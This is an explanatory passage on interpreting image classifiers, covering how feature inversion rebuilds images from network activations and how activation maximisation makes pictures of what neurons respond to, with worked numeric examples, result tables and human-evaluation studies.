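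The five-pixel example from the section on deconvnets shows one step. Its input was (0, 2, 5, 1, 4), and its code is the two pooled values, (3, 3), the largest rise in each half of the row. Using only the squared distance between the codes, and a step size of 0.1:

```
starting noise      1     0     1     0     2
its code                  1           2
gradient            0     4    -4     2    -2
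after one step      1  -0.4   1.4  -0.2   2.2
its code                1.8         2.4
```

The squared distance has fallen from 5 to 1.8. Further steps lead to (1, −1, 2, −0.5, 2.5), whose code is exactly (3, 3). This image still contains falls in brightness left over from the noise, because falls do not affect the code. A total variation penalty flattens them. If the penalty is weak, the search ends close to one of these four images, apart from a constant added to every pixel:

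```
0  3  3  3  6
0  3  3  6  6
0  0  3  3  6
0  0  3  6  6
```

All four have the code (3, 3), and the starting noise determines which one the search finds. The code records two rises of 3, but not their exact positions or that the original got darker between them.

### A low error does not mean a good picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the codes of 100 photographs from outside AlexNet's training set. They defined the error as the distance between the rebuilt image's code and the original code, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs. The error was 10.0% after the first convolution, 19.0% after the pooling step of layer 5, 15.5% for layer 7 and 8.5% for the category scores in layer 8.

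The pictures still got worse with depth. The convolutional layers gave faithful but increasingly fuzzy copies of the photograph, while the fully connected layers gave collections of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. The low error at the top means only that the search found an image to which the network responds in almost the same way as it does to the photograph. With a much weaker total variation penalty, the error for layer 8 fell further, to 5.3%, but the images barely looked natural.

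Starting from different noise gives different images for the same code, and their differences suggest what the layer ignores. For a photograph of flamingos, the images rebuilt from layers 7 and 8 contained several copies of the birds or their parts at different positions and sizes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) similarly reports that, for a newer network trained to match images with captions, different starts gave images with the same content, some of them mirrored.

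The search can also use part of a layer. AlexNet's early layers are split into two halves, one for each graphics card. Although the design didn't assign the halves different roles, images that Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt from one half showed mostly blurred colour, while those from the other showed mostly fine light and dark detail.

### Training a second network to invert the first

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate network for each layer of AlexNet to predict the image from the code. For layer 8, this inverse network has three fully connected layers followed by five that each double the width and height of the feature maps and then apply a convolution. Training minimises the average of

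‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

over the ImageNet training photographs, where f is the inverse network. Training is slow, but afterwards each image takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

Many images can share a code, and the single guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average. In the five-pixel example, suppose that the four images above are the only possible ones and are equally common. Their average is

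```
0  1.5  3  4.5  6
```

The average of the four images has a squared error of 4.5 whichever image was the original, whereas always guessing one of the four gives an average error of 9. But the average is a steady slope with no clear step, and its code is (1.5, 1.5), not (3, 3). In photographs, this averaging appears as blur wherever the code does not determine the details. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much variation the layer ignores.

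Dosovitskiy and Brox's images from the convolutional layers closely resembled the originals. Their images from layers 6 to 8 were blurry, but the colours and the rough outlines and positions of objects were still right. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from the same layers were sharper but lost both colour and position. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that the upper layers are much less invariant to colour and position than one might expect.

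The two results are compatible. The search stops at an image whose code is close to the original's, and the small remaining difference may contain the colour information. An inverse network can learn from a million photographs how such small differences relate to colour. So a layer probably ignores less than the variety among images found by search suggests.

To find out why detail is lost, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with the inverse network, solely to rebuild the image. The errors for the higher layers fell sharply, and images rebuilt from layer 5 became almost perfect. The codes were the same size as before, so much of the detail had originally been lost because AlexNet was trained to classify.

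### What the category scores contain

The network's probabilities determine the 1,000 category scores in layer 8 except for a constant added to all of them, so the two contain nearly the same information. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple and found that they could recover the colour precisely from the scores.

They then rebuilt each image twice more, once from only the five largest scores and once from the other 995, setting the remaining scores to zero each time. Removing the top five made little difference, while keeping only those five lost most of the image. The information about colour and layout is therefore mostly in the scores of categories with low predicted probabilities. Because the test compares 5 scores with 995, it doesn't establish that a typical low score carries more information than a high one.

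Another test replaced every non-zero activation in a layer with the same fixed value, so that the code recorded only which neurons were active. This hardly changed the images rebuilt from layer 6, and changed those from layer 7 only slightly more. Randomly setting half the activations to zero degraded the images more. Almost everything recoverable from layer 6 is therefore in the pattern of active neurons, which is the same kind of record as the masks in the previous section.

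### Sharper images from three losses

In 2016 the same researchers set out to remove the blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained the inverse network on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv + λ_img L_img

L_img is the squared pixel error, as before. L_feat is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt image in the features of a comparison network, usually layer 5 of AlexNet. This perceptual loss is large when a texture is missing but small when it is only slightly displaced. L_adv is an adversarial loss. Another network learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real photographs, and L_adv falls as that network classifies more of the rebuilt images as real.

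They tested what each loss contributed by rebuilding images from layer 6. With the pixel loss alone, the images were blurry. Adding the adversarial loss made them sharp, but they no longer showed the objects in the original, because any realistic image that roughly fits the blur satisfies both losses. When they removed only the adversarial loss from the full set, the images were noisy. When they removed only the pixel loss, the method still worked, but training was less stable and the images had artefacts at their borders.

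The comparison of the methods gives the error in pixels and then the error in the code, each as a percentage of the average distance between two different photographs.

| Method | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by gradient steps | 71% / 19% | 80% / 19% | 82% / 16% | 84% / 9% |
| Inverse network, pixel loss (2015) | 35% / – | 51% / – | 56% / – | 58% / – |
| Inverse network, three losses | 43% / 37% | 55% / 48% | 61% / 45% | 63% / 29% |

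The search produces images that match the code but not the pixels. The inverse network trained on pixels alone does the opposite. A version for layer 6 had a pixel error of 46% but a code error of 79%, so AlexNet responds to the blurred image quite differently from the original. Training with all three losses gives a compromise. The resulting images look much better than those of the 2015 network, even though their pixel errors are higher. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white stripes, for which a plain grey image has half the pixel error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width.

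*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) tested such feature distances against a large collection of human similarity judgements. For several kinds of network, these distances matched the human judgements far better than the older measures did. The resulting measure, LPIPS, is now commonly used to train inverse networks and evaluate their output.

### How much comes from the inverse network itself

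An inverse network learns what photographs usually look like and uses this knowledge, called a prior, to fill in what the code leaves out. The clearest evidence comes from three hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures that Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted in 2015. They computed these descriptions from greyscale versions of the photographs, so the codes contained no colour. The inverse networks still produced green grass and blue sky, though they left some areas grey, such as people, and got some colours wrong.

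A realistic detail in a rebuilt image may therefore be a guess. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) make the guessing explicit in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*. Their method predicts the average of the images that fit a code and how widely these images vary, then draws a random starting point from that range. A pretrained image generator, guided by the code, turns this starting point into a realistic image in several small steps. Each draw gives a different image for the same code.

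PSNR measures pixel accuracy in decibels. Higher is better, and an extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. For ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, the PSNR was 21.87 and the LPIPS distance was 0.421 when the generator took a single step, which in theory returns the average image. With 20 evaluations of the generator, the added detail made the images look much more like the originals, lowering the LPIPS distance to 0.171, but it also made them slightly less accurate pixel by pixel, lowering the PSNR to 20.78.

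An older method in the same comparison, FeatInv, got the highest score on an image-quality measure that ignores the original, but its PSNR, which measures closeness to the original, was only 15.17. Sharpness alone is therefore poor evidence of what a layer has kept. Running the rebuilt image through the network again and comparing the codes is a better check, but the gradient search shows that images with closely matching codes can still differ greatly.

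### Inverting current vision encoders

Most current vision encoders, the networks that turn images into features for other programs, are transformers. They divide an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) describes one encoder that turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 lists of 768 numbers. That is 150,528 numbers, the same as in the original image with its three colour values per pixel, so any loss of information is not explained by the encoder having too few numbers to store it.

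Inverse networks trained for SigLIP and SigLIP2 reconstructed images better from SigLIP2's features at all four image sizes tested. The two models have the same design, but SigLIP learned only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. These extra tasks are the likely reason for the better reconstructions, though SigLIP2 also learned from captions in many languages and SigLIP only from English ones.

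They also used the inverse network to test how the features represent colour. They looked for a matrix Q that turns the features of each patch into the features of the same patch with red and blue swapped. Swapping twice restores the image, so they required QQ = I. They also required Q to preserve lengths. They fitted Q on 1,024 images without using the inverse network. When they applied Q to the features of other images, the inverse network produced those images with red and blue swapped. This is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction, because Q correctly predicts how a change in the features will change the picture.

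Gradient search is less dependable with these encoders. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that it was unstable for CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, and often produced a single flat colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues rebuilt images from CLIP's features with a trained inverse network, so these failures don't mean the information is missing.

Image generators have given researchers a practical reason to invert encoders. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, or inverse networks, on three frozen encoders. They used a pixel loss, LPIPS and an adversarial loss, much the same combination as in 2016. All three decoders had a lower, and so better, rFID score than a widely used autoencoder built to reconstruct images. But rFID compares the overall statistics of the rebuilt and original photographs, so it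 doesn't measure how closely each copy matches its original.

In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), Singh, Zheng and colleagues report that a decoder using only an encoder's last layer had an rFID of 0.60, slightly better than the purpose-built autoencoder's 0.62, but a PSNR of only 18.93. Adding up the outputs of 23 layers of the encoder, DINOv3-L, raised the PSNR to 27.03, cutting the squared error to about a sixth. The encoder was unchanged, so the missing detail was already in its earlier layers.

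In *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the five shallowest layers contribute most to reconstruction. Leaving out one shallow layer lowered the PSNR by up to 3 decibels, but by less than 0.5 when the decoder had been trained on random subsets of layers. Part of the apparent loss therefore came from the decoder, so reconstruction quality gives only a lower limit on how much of the image the features contain.

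### Recoverable information may go unused

An inverse network uses any information that helps it rebuild the image, whether or not the original network uses it. Singh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on DINOv3-L's features. The extra detail from summing 23 layers had improved the reconstructions, but it did not help the classifier recognise objects. The classifier was correct 85.39% of the time with the last layer alone and 85.24% with the sum.

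The encoders that Zheng and colleagues compared show the same gap. MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden patches, had by far the best rFID (0.16), but a simple classifier on its features was only 68.0% accurate. DINOv2 had an rFID of 0.49, and the classifier on its features was 84.5% accurate.

Compressing a network's features gives more direct evidence of how much detail its later layers need. Perera and colleagues heavily compressed ConvNeXt's features before passing them to the later layers, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points from 86.4%. When they retrained their inversion method on the compressed features, its PSNR fell from 20.78 to 16.78, which means about two and a half times the squared error, and its LPIPS distance doubled. The later layers evidently needed little of the detail that the compression destroyed.

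To learn whether a network uses something visible in a reconstruction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) pictured groups of features that favoured the network's answer, then intervened on those groups separately. In all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size, this reduced the network's preference for its answer more than the same intervention on random groups did. The evidence that these features matter comes from the intervention, since the pictures only suggest what the features represent.

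## Which image would excite a neuron most?

Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible. Like feature inversion, it changes the pixels in small gradient steps, but it raises a single activation instead of matching a whole layer. It usually starts from random noise rather than a photograph. The result may not look like anything, and most work on the method since 2009 has tried to make its images recognisable.

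### The best input for a linear neuron

Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, no bias and no ReLU. Its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. This has no largest value, because doubling the input doubles the activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, therefore fixed the norm of the input, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂²), at some value ρ and looked for

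x* = the input with ‖x‖ = ρ for which h(x) is largest

Suppose a neuron has weights (3, 4) and the input's norm ρ is fixed at 1. The input (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the highest possible. The weighted sum equals ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the input, so it is largest when the two point the same way. The weights have norm 5, so the best input is (3, 4) divided by 5, or (0.6, 0.8).

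### Neurons with several peaks

No such formula exists for a neuron in a deeper layer, so Erhan and colleagues started with random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them along the gradient of the neuron's activation. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images. For the linear neuron, a step of size 0.1 from (1, 0) leads to (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to norm 1 gives (0.96, 0.29). The activation rises from 3 to 4.04.

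With a non-linear neuron, the search can end at a local maximum, a peak that is not the highest one. Suppose that a neuron adds up the outputs of two ReLU neurons with opposite weights:

h = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 0.8 × ReLU(−3x₁ − 4x₂)

Among inputs of norm 1, the neuron's activation has one peak of 5 at (0.6, 0.8) and another of 4 at (−0.6, −0.8). A search from (1, 0) reaches the first peak, but a search from (−1, 0) stops at the second because no small step from there raises the activation.

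Erhan and colleagues expected deep neurons to have many such peaks. They studied networks trained without labels on 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran nine searches for each neuron, but most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer neurons gave shapes resembling digits, and others gave corners. Each pattern mostly activated only the neuron it was made for, so these pictures depended on the neuron, unlike many backward pictures from deep layers.

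When they used patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the results from different starting points no longer agreed. They suspected that the method had worked so well before only because the earlier images were simple.

### Pictures of a category

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet. They chose the neurons that output the category scores, whose meaning is known from the labels. For a category c, they searched for the image I that maximises

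S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the score and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large pixel values. The penalty replaces the fixed norm. For the linear neuron above, the best input is the weights divided by 2λ, so λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8), and a smaller λ gives the same pattern with more contrast. The search started from an image of zeros. The network had learned from photographs with the average training image subtracted, so the researchers added that average back to the result.

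They maximised the score and not the probability that the network computes from it, which is

P_c = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S) over all categories)

If there are only two categories, dog and cat, and each has a score of 3, the probability of "dog" is 50%. Raising the dog score to 6 makes it 95%, but so does lowering the cat score to 0 instead. A search that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing whatever looks like a cat, without drawing a dog. Simonyan and colleagues got less clear images by maximising the probability than by maximising the score. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from the scores, but suggests that this may be because the probability is harder to optimise.

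### Why an unrestricted search produces noise

Without further restrictions, the search returns high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly but mean nothing to people. The search can use any combination of pixel values, including ones that never occur in photographs, and training did nothing to stop the neuron from responding to them. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

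This explains why meaningless patterns can work, but not why they are so fine. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to pooling and to strides greater than 1. Take a filter three pixels wide, with every weight equal to 1, that moves along a row of seven pixels with a stride of 2. It fits in three positions. The gradient of the sum of its three outputs is:

```
pixel       1   2   3   4   5   6   7
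gradient    1   1   2   1   2   1   1
```

The third and fifth pixels each lie under two positions of the filter, so every step brightens them twice as much as their neighbours. This produces stripes that reflect the filter's spacing rather than what the filter detects. In two dimensions, the stripes become a checkerboard.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) offer another explanation in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Photographs contain much more broad variation than fine detail, so filters for broad patterns are usually more active. In the first layer of networks they studied, the five edge filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five that detect the finest patterns. For both kinds to influence a second-layer neuron equally, the fine filters need weights about 17 times as large. Backpropagation multiplies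 by these weights, so the gradient favours fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and it could be true alongside the explanation from strides.

### Blurring and clipping

To get recognisable images, researchers add a prior, which is any rule that favours images resembling photographs. The total variation penalty used in feature inversion is one example. Yosinski and colleagues instead altered the image directly after each gradient step:

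x ← r(x + η × gradient)

where η is the step size and r is a combination of four operations:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate the image.
- Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, usually once every four steps to save time.
- Clipping by size sets the weakest pixels to zero. Otherwise, every pixel drifts towards some pattern that raises the activation slightly, and the background fills up.
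- Clipping by contribution sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation. It estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient.

The two kinds of clipping can remove different pixels. A pixel with a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1 contributes about 0.05, while one with a value of 0.2 and a gradient of 2 contributes about 0.4. Clipping by size would remove the pixel with a value of 0.2 first, while clipping by contribution would start with the pixel with a value of 0.5.

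Here is the effect of blurring on two repeating patterns, when each pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's:

```
fine pattern       4  -4   4  -4   4  -4
blurred            0   0   0   0   0   0

broad pattern      4   4   4  -4  -4  -4
blurred            2   4   2  -2  -4  -2
```

Blurring removes the fine pattern and keeps the broad one, but it also shrinks the sharp drop in the middle from 8 to 4. It therefore weakens real edges, which a neuron may well respond to.

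Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that gave recognisable images in different styles. They found that people could nearly always guess the category from a set of these images. But they had chosen the settings by looking at the images, so how recognisable the images are reflects the choice of settings as well as the network.

The synthetic images revealed things that the photographs producing the strongest responses did not show. One fifth-layer channel responded most to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in another picture. The synthetic images partly showed this response to flowers, although none of the channel's top nine photographs contained any.

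### Inceptionism and DeepDream

The method reached a wide audience in June 2015 through a Google blog post, *Inceptionism*. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) turned noise into images of bananas and other objects, using a prior that required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. Their images of dumbbells always included a muscular arm. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The prior can't supply an arm, so the arm is good evidence about the network.

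They also started from a photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer had already detected in it. *Feature Visualization* gives the objective as the sum of the layer's squared activations. Squaring favours the neurons that are already most active. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, the gradients of their squares with respect to the activations are 6 and 2, so the search pushes three times as hard to strengthen the first neuron. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like a bird, which excites the bird neurons further, until a detailed bird appears. Low layers added strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers added whole objects, mostly animals because the network had learned mainly from pictures of animals.

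Two weeks later, the same researchers released the code in *DeepDream* (2015), which became the name for this kind of picture. A DeepDream image gives an impression of how complex a layer's features are, but it mixes many neurons and depends on the starting photograph, so it doesn't show what any particular neuron detects. Google later returned to single neurons with Lucid, a software library based on the DeepDream work. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives the example of showing that a network has detected a floppy ear and how much this raises the probability of "Labrador retriever".

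### Shifting the image and searching in waves

DeepDream also introduced jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step to counteract the stripes in the example above. If the image moves by one pixel, the double gradient falls on different pixels, and over many steps the differences average out. A broad shape excites the neuron in either position, so it remains in the image.

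*Feature Visualization* extends the idea to other small changes. At each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern keeps growing only if it still excites the neuron after these changes.

The other main technique in *Feature Visualization* changes what the search adjusts. The search adjusts the waves of the image's Fourier transform instead of the pixels, and scales them so that the broad waves, which are strongest in photographs, change faster. An image with just two pixels shows the effect. Suppose the gradient is (3, −1). This is the sum of a broad part, (1, 1), and a fine part, (2, −2):

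```
                        broad part     fine part     step
adjusting pixels         (1, 1)         (2, -2)      (3, -1)
broad wave scaled by 2   (4, 4)         (2, -2)      (6,  2)
```

The scale of 2 applies twice, once in the gradient for the wave and once when the wave changes the pixels, so the broad part grows fourfold. The first step mainly increases the contrast between the two pixels, while the second mainly brightens both.

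Adjusting waves instead of pixels does not change where the peaks are, because the gradient with respect to the waves is zero exactly where the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero. But it can change which peak the search reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether the technique mainly speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. They could not compare the final results because their searches were still improving after many steps.

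### Searching through an image generator

Hand-written rules capture only simple properties of photographs. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a learned prior instead. They took one of the inverse networks that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained with three losses, which turns the 4,096 activations of AlexNet's layer 6 into a realistic image. Instead of adjusting pixels, their search adjusts the code y that goes into this generator G, maximising

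h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Backpropagation carries the gradient from the neuron through the image and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Keeping each number in the code within its usual range for real photographs improved the images considerably.

The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, with a single object in a plausible setting. Generators that used codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code controls only a small region of the image, so nothing coordinates the regions, whereas a number in layer 6 can affect the whole image.

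The generator can produce little except realistic images, so their realism might have nothing to do with the neuron. To test this, the researchers trained three networks, each on 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs and 1,000 categories of altered ones. For the first network, the altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled; for the second, their colour channels were swapped; and for the third, they were blurred. The researchers used the same generator for all three networks. The images it produced for the altered categories showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurred details, while those for the ordinary categories often looked normal. The generator can therefore show what a neuron has learned even when that is unnatural.

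The method produced poor images of human and animal faces, even for neurons that other methods had linked to faces. Image quality also fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose designs differ from that of the network used to train the generator. A poor image may therefore reflect the limits of the generator rather than those of the neuron.

### The price of a realistic picture

*Feature Visualization* places these methods on a scale from unrestricted search to choosing among real photographs. Unrestricted search depends only on the network but produces noise. Real photographs look natural but also contain things that tend to accompany what the neuron detects. A stronger prior moves a method towards the photographs, so more of the picture comes from the prior. If the prior only concerns neighbouring pixels, an arm attached to a dumbbell is informative about the network. The arm would be less informative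 if the prior were a generator trained on the same photographs as the network, in which arms and dumbbells always appeared together.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured part of this trade-off. Their method, MACO, also adjusts waves but fixes the strength of each one at its average over the ImageNet photographs, so the search can change only the phases. Fine patterns can't take over the image because the search can't strengthen the fine waves. Changing only the phases also suits human vision, since people recognise objects mainly by phase.

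MACO needs only two random changes at each step, a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image and some added noise. The earlier Fourier method used ten in this comparison. The researchers removed these changes one at a time while visualising categories in FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They measured how far the images were from real photographs of the category, in terms of a network's activations, and how high the category score was:

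| Method | Distance from real photographs | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crop and noise | 618 | 5.05 |
| MACO with noise only | 680 | 8.18 |
| MACO with neither | 707 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method with its random changes | 673 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without them | 736 | 12.4 |

The images that excited the neuron most were the least realistic. Most of the loss in activation came from the random changes. Fixing the strengths of the waves lowered activation only slightly, from 12.4 to 11.7, at least when neither method used random changes. So the most recognisable picture that these methods produce is a compromise between high activation and realism, and other images excite the neuron more.

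### One picture can hide several preferences

Even a perfect search for the highest peak would show only one of the things that excite a neuron. For the two-peak neuron above, it would always return (0.6, 0.8) and miss the opposite pattern, which has 80% of the effect. An ordinary search can also mix several patterns that excite the neuron in one image. A neuron for bell peppers has to respond to both red and green ones, and the objective doesn't require different parts of the image to match in colour.

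Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, dealt with this by choosing the starting points. For a category such as "grocery store", their method works as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the category through the network and record the activations of layer 7.
2. Reduce each photograph's activations to a point on a two-dimensional map, so that similar photographs lie close together.
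3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Start one search from each average image.

For "grocery store", the different starting points produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For hidden neurons, the researchers used the 1,000 validation images that activated each neuron most. In layers 1 and 2 the different starting points produced similar pictures, but from layer 3 upwards they differed more and more. One layer 6 neuron's picture seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The photographs that activated this neuron most also included whales and sharks, so it may respond to anything underwater.

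If the search starts from averaged photographs, the resulting picture may again inherit its content from a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues found that the search usually kept the colours and type of scene but redrew the objects, changing the number of ostriches, for example. Sometimes it replaced the starting image altogether. A photograph of a stuffed pepper led to a whole pepper, and for one hidden neuron, starting images of a photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. Details that the search adds or changes are therefore better evidence about the neuron than details it keeps. A search for "fishing reel" that began with a fish on grass added more fish instead of reels, which suggests that fish raise the score for that category.

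*Feature Visualization* uses a method that needs no photographs. It searches for several images at once, with a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For the two-peak neuron, suppose the score is the sum of the two activations minus k times the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. If both inputs are at the higher peak, the cosine is 1 and the score is 5 + 5 − k. If they are at different peaks, the cosine is −1 and the score is 5 + 4 + k. For any k above 0.5, the best pair has one input at each peak.

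For real images, comparing pixels would let the search satisfy the term by simply moving an object. The program instead computes a table G for each image, with an entry for every pair of feature maps i and j in a layer:

G_ij = sum over all positions of (activation in map i × activation in map j)

The table records which features occur together but not where. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of different images.

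The ordinary picture for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs that excited the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. The pictures for another neuron showed cats, foxes and cars, which makes that neuron polysemantic.

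The diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ. It also may not separate the kinds of image a neuron responds to as a person would. For a neuron that responds to balls, it does not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls. Neither method shows how many kinds of image a neuron responds to, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters or images.

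### Vision transformers and other recent networks

The Fourier method worked well on the networks of its time but less well on later ones. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten pictures for each ImageNet category in a vision transformer, and found that the pictures had much more fine detail than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

To compare the Fourier method with MACO, Fel and colleagues showed the pictures to six other classifiers and recorded how often these chose the intended category. For pictures made from the vision transformer, they did so 48% to 84% of the time with MACO and 25% to 62% with the Fourier method, depending on the classifier. But pictures score higher on this test when they show what all the networks have in common. As Fel and colleagues acknowledge, a picture that faithfully showed a peculiarity of one network might have to look unnatural,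 and would then score worse.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used the Fourier method on three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, so they treated one position in these lists as a channel and maximised its values over all the patches. The first two layers gave fine dots and stripes, and layer 5 gave more complex, global patterns. The transformer's category pictures were more diffuse than those of the convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the way transformers combine information from distant patches. The Fourier method's known weakness on transformers could also explain it, but they did not use MACO to check.

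Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that the pictures MACO makes for newer networks still repeat the same pattern many times. Fixing the strengths of the waves does not prevent this, so they stopped maximising the activation. They instead look for an image whose activations have the same distribution in each channel as those of reference photographs. For a hidden neuron, the references are the photograph patches that excite it most.

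To compare two distributions, the program sorts the activations and matches the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Suppose that one channel has four positions and the reference values are 9, 2, 1 and 0:

```
candidate image     9   7   1   8
matched target      9   1   0   2
```

The candidate has three strong responses where the reference has one. The mean squared difference is (0 + 36 + 1 + 36) / 4 = 18.25, and the search lowers it by weakening two of the three. The positions don't matter, so the object can appear anywhere.

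Copying the references would also copy whatever usually surrounds the feature, such as the grass around animals. To avoid this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen neuron, which they compute with a backward pass. VITAL's category pictures, including those for large vision transformers, show far less repetition than MACO's, though all the methods had trouble with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL relies more on photographs than MACO does, because it matches the activations produced by particular photographs. If the neuron also responds to something absent from those photographs, as with the flowers in Yosinski and colleagues' example, VITAL is unlikely to show it.

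### Maximising combinations of neurons

Recent work often maximises a combination of neurons instead of a single one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of numbers, most of them zero for any given image, so each number is more likely to represent one feature. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to these numbers. It starts from noise, penalises total variation and large pixel values, and randomly changes the image.

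*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses such pictures to explain a classifier's answers in words. For each photograph, the method finds the six neurons that contributed most to the answer and uses MACO to make one picture that maximises the sum of their activations. It then searches a list of phrases for those that best match the picture. For a photograph of a cat, it gave "whisker spots", while an earlier method that used the features of the whole photograph gave "cushions".

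They also tested whether each picture kept the evidence for the original answer by checking whether the classifier put it in the same category as the photograph. When the pictures maximised single neurons, the categories matched for 92% of pictures from the convolutional network ResNet-50 but only 11% from a vision transformer. When they used six numbers from a sparse autoencoder instead, the share fell to 83% for ResNet-50 but rose to 99% for the transformer. Since MACO made the pictures in both cases, the transformer's low figure came mainly from the choice of what to maximise. The transformer's strongest single neurons were evidently poor indicators of the features behind its answers.

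## Can a person tell from such pictures what a neuron responds to?

For years, researchers judged pictures of neurons mainly by looking at them. A stricter test is whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

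The second term matters because people can often guess well without any explanation. By this measure, the optimised pictures that activation maximisation produces help, but in experiments on hidden layers they have helped no more than ordinary photographs that excite the same neuron.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such experiment on hidden layers. They used InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) and measured a feature map's response to an image by its average activation. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that excited the map strongly and one that excited it very little, and had to pick the one that excited it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

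To help with the choice, the screen also showed reference images, which were either other photographs or optimised pictures made with the method in *Feature Visualization*. The fullest version had nine images that excited the map strongly and nine that excited it very little.

Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 feature maps. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 maps. The participants chose correctly this often:

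| Reference images | Optimised pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Experiment 2: nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Experiment 2: one strongest only | 64% | 73% |

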